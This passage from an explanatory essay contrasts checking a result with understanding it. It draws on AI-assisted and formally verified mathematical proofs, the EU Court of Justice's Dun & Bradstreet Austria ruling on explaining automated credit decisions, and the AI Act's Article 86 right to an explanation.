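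Better writing alone won't solve the problem. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often marks a place where the author struggled, so readers know to slow down. When AI polishes the writing, it can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so the proof is easy to read but hard to learn from.

Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even when a computer has verified it. By this standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it, since he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

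One objection to Tao's rule is that nobody else could have started digesting the proof if Alpöge had kept it to himself. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists the work that followed within days, including a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola wrote with Claude, which identifies the steps still taken on trust. The rule therefore makes more sense for journals than for the first public release of a proof.

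### Contesting an automated decision

A mathematician can usually wait for a better explanation, but someone who has been refused a loan or a contract may need one soon. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what such a person can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The credit company refused to add to what it had already told her, arguing that saying more would reveal a trade secret.

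An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data were weighted equally, which was not enough for her to understand the result. The information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The explanation was short and easy to read, but it didn't appear to describe how she had been assessed.

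Vienna's city council still declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

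The Court of Justice reasoned instead from the purpose of the information. People have a right to express their view of a fully automated decision and to contest it, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

This rules out handing over only a complex formula, because someone like CK may not be able to tell from it which facts about her mattered. A detailed description of every step, like the log of 300 rules that the bank's applicant couldn't follow, fails for the same reason. The Court added that the complexity of a process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

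It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. That could help her correct a wrong date or argue that the criterion is unfair. But a single example could leave out another important factor, such as her postcode, which might be her best grounds for a complaint.

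If a company thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access in such cases. An authority with the formula could also test whether the short explanation matches it, which CK could not do from the explanation alone.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

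The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the current text, which applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

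The wording of Article 86 doesn't mention contesting the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 86 unchanged. That article has applied since 2 August 2026, the general application date in the amended text (reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). However, the amendment postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in the annex until 2 December 2027. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

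Another provision may delay the right's practical effect. If a high-risk system was in use before the main rules apply, the Act generally covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that keeps using its current system, even from Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. People can still use the GDPR right in the meantime.

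### What each purpose requires

The table compares four reasons for wanting to examine a process:

| Purpose | Is checking enough? | What someone still has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing that a result is correct | Yes, if there is a precise standard | What the standard means |
| Finding a fault | Partly | What the process is supposed to do |
| Contesting a decision | No | Which facts decided it and why they counted |
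| Learning something reusable | No | The ideas behind the result |

Loan decisions lack the unusually precise standard of correctness that mathematics has. A program can confirm that a bank followed its rules, but this doesn't show that the rules are fair.

Checking can also find many faults without showing which ones matter. McBurnett describes how about 90 people and their coding agents translated Masullo's 940-page proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, but some of these may have been misprints. The group also had to work out how the argument fitted together, and found that it depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof assumed what it was meant to prove.

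To contest a decision, a person needs reasons they can dispute. If CK learned only that five independent programs had recalculated her score and got the same number, she would know that the arithmetic was right, but not whether the company had used an old address or given too much weight to her age.

Reusing a result takes more understanding than relying on it. For example, only someone who knew the reason for MYCIN's rule about tetracycline could adapt it. But people may not need to understand every detail before they can reuse a result. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems within ten days of the Riemann announcement, although Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems that the formal proof assumes. It is unclear how much of the method people at Axiom understood and how much of the work they left to AI.
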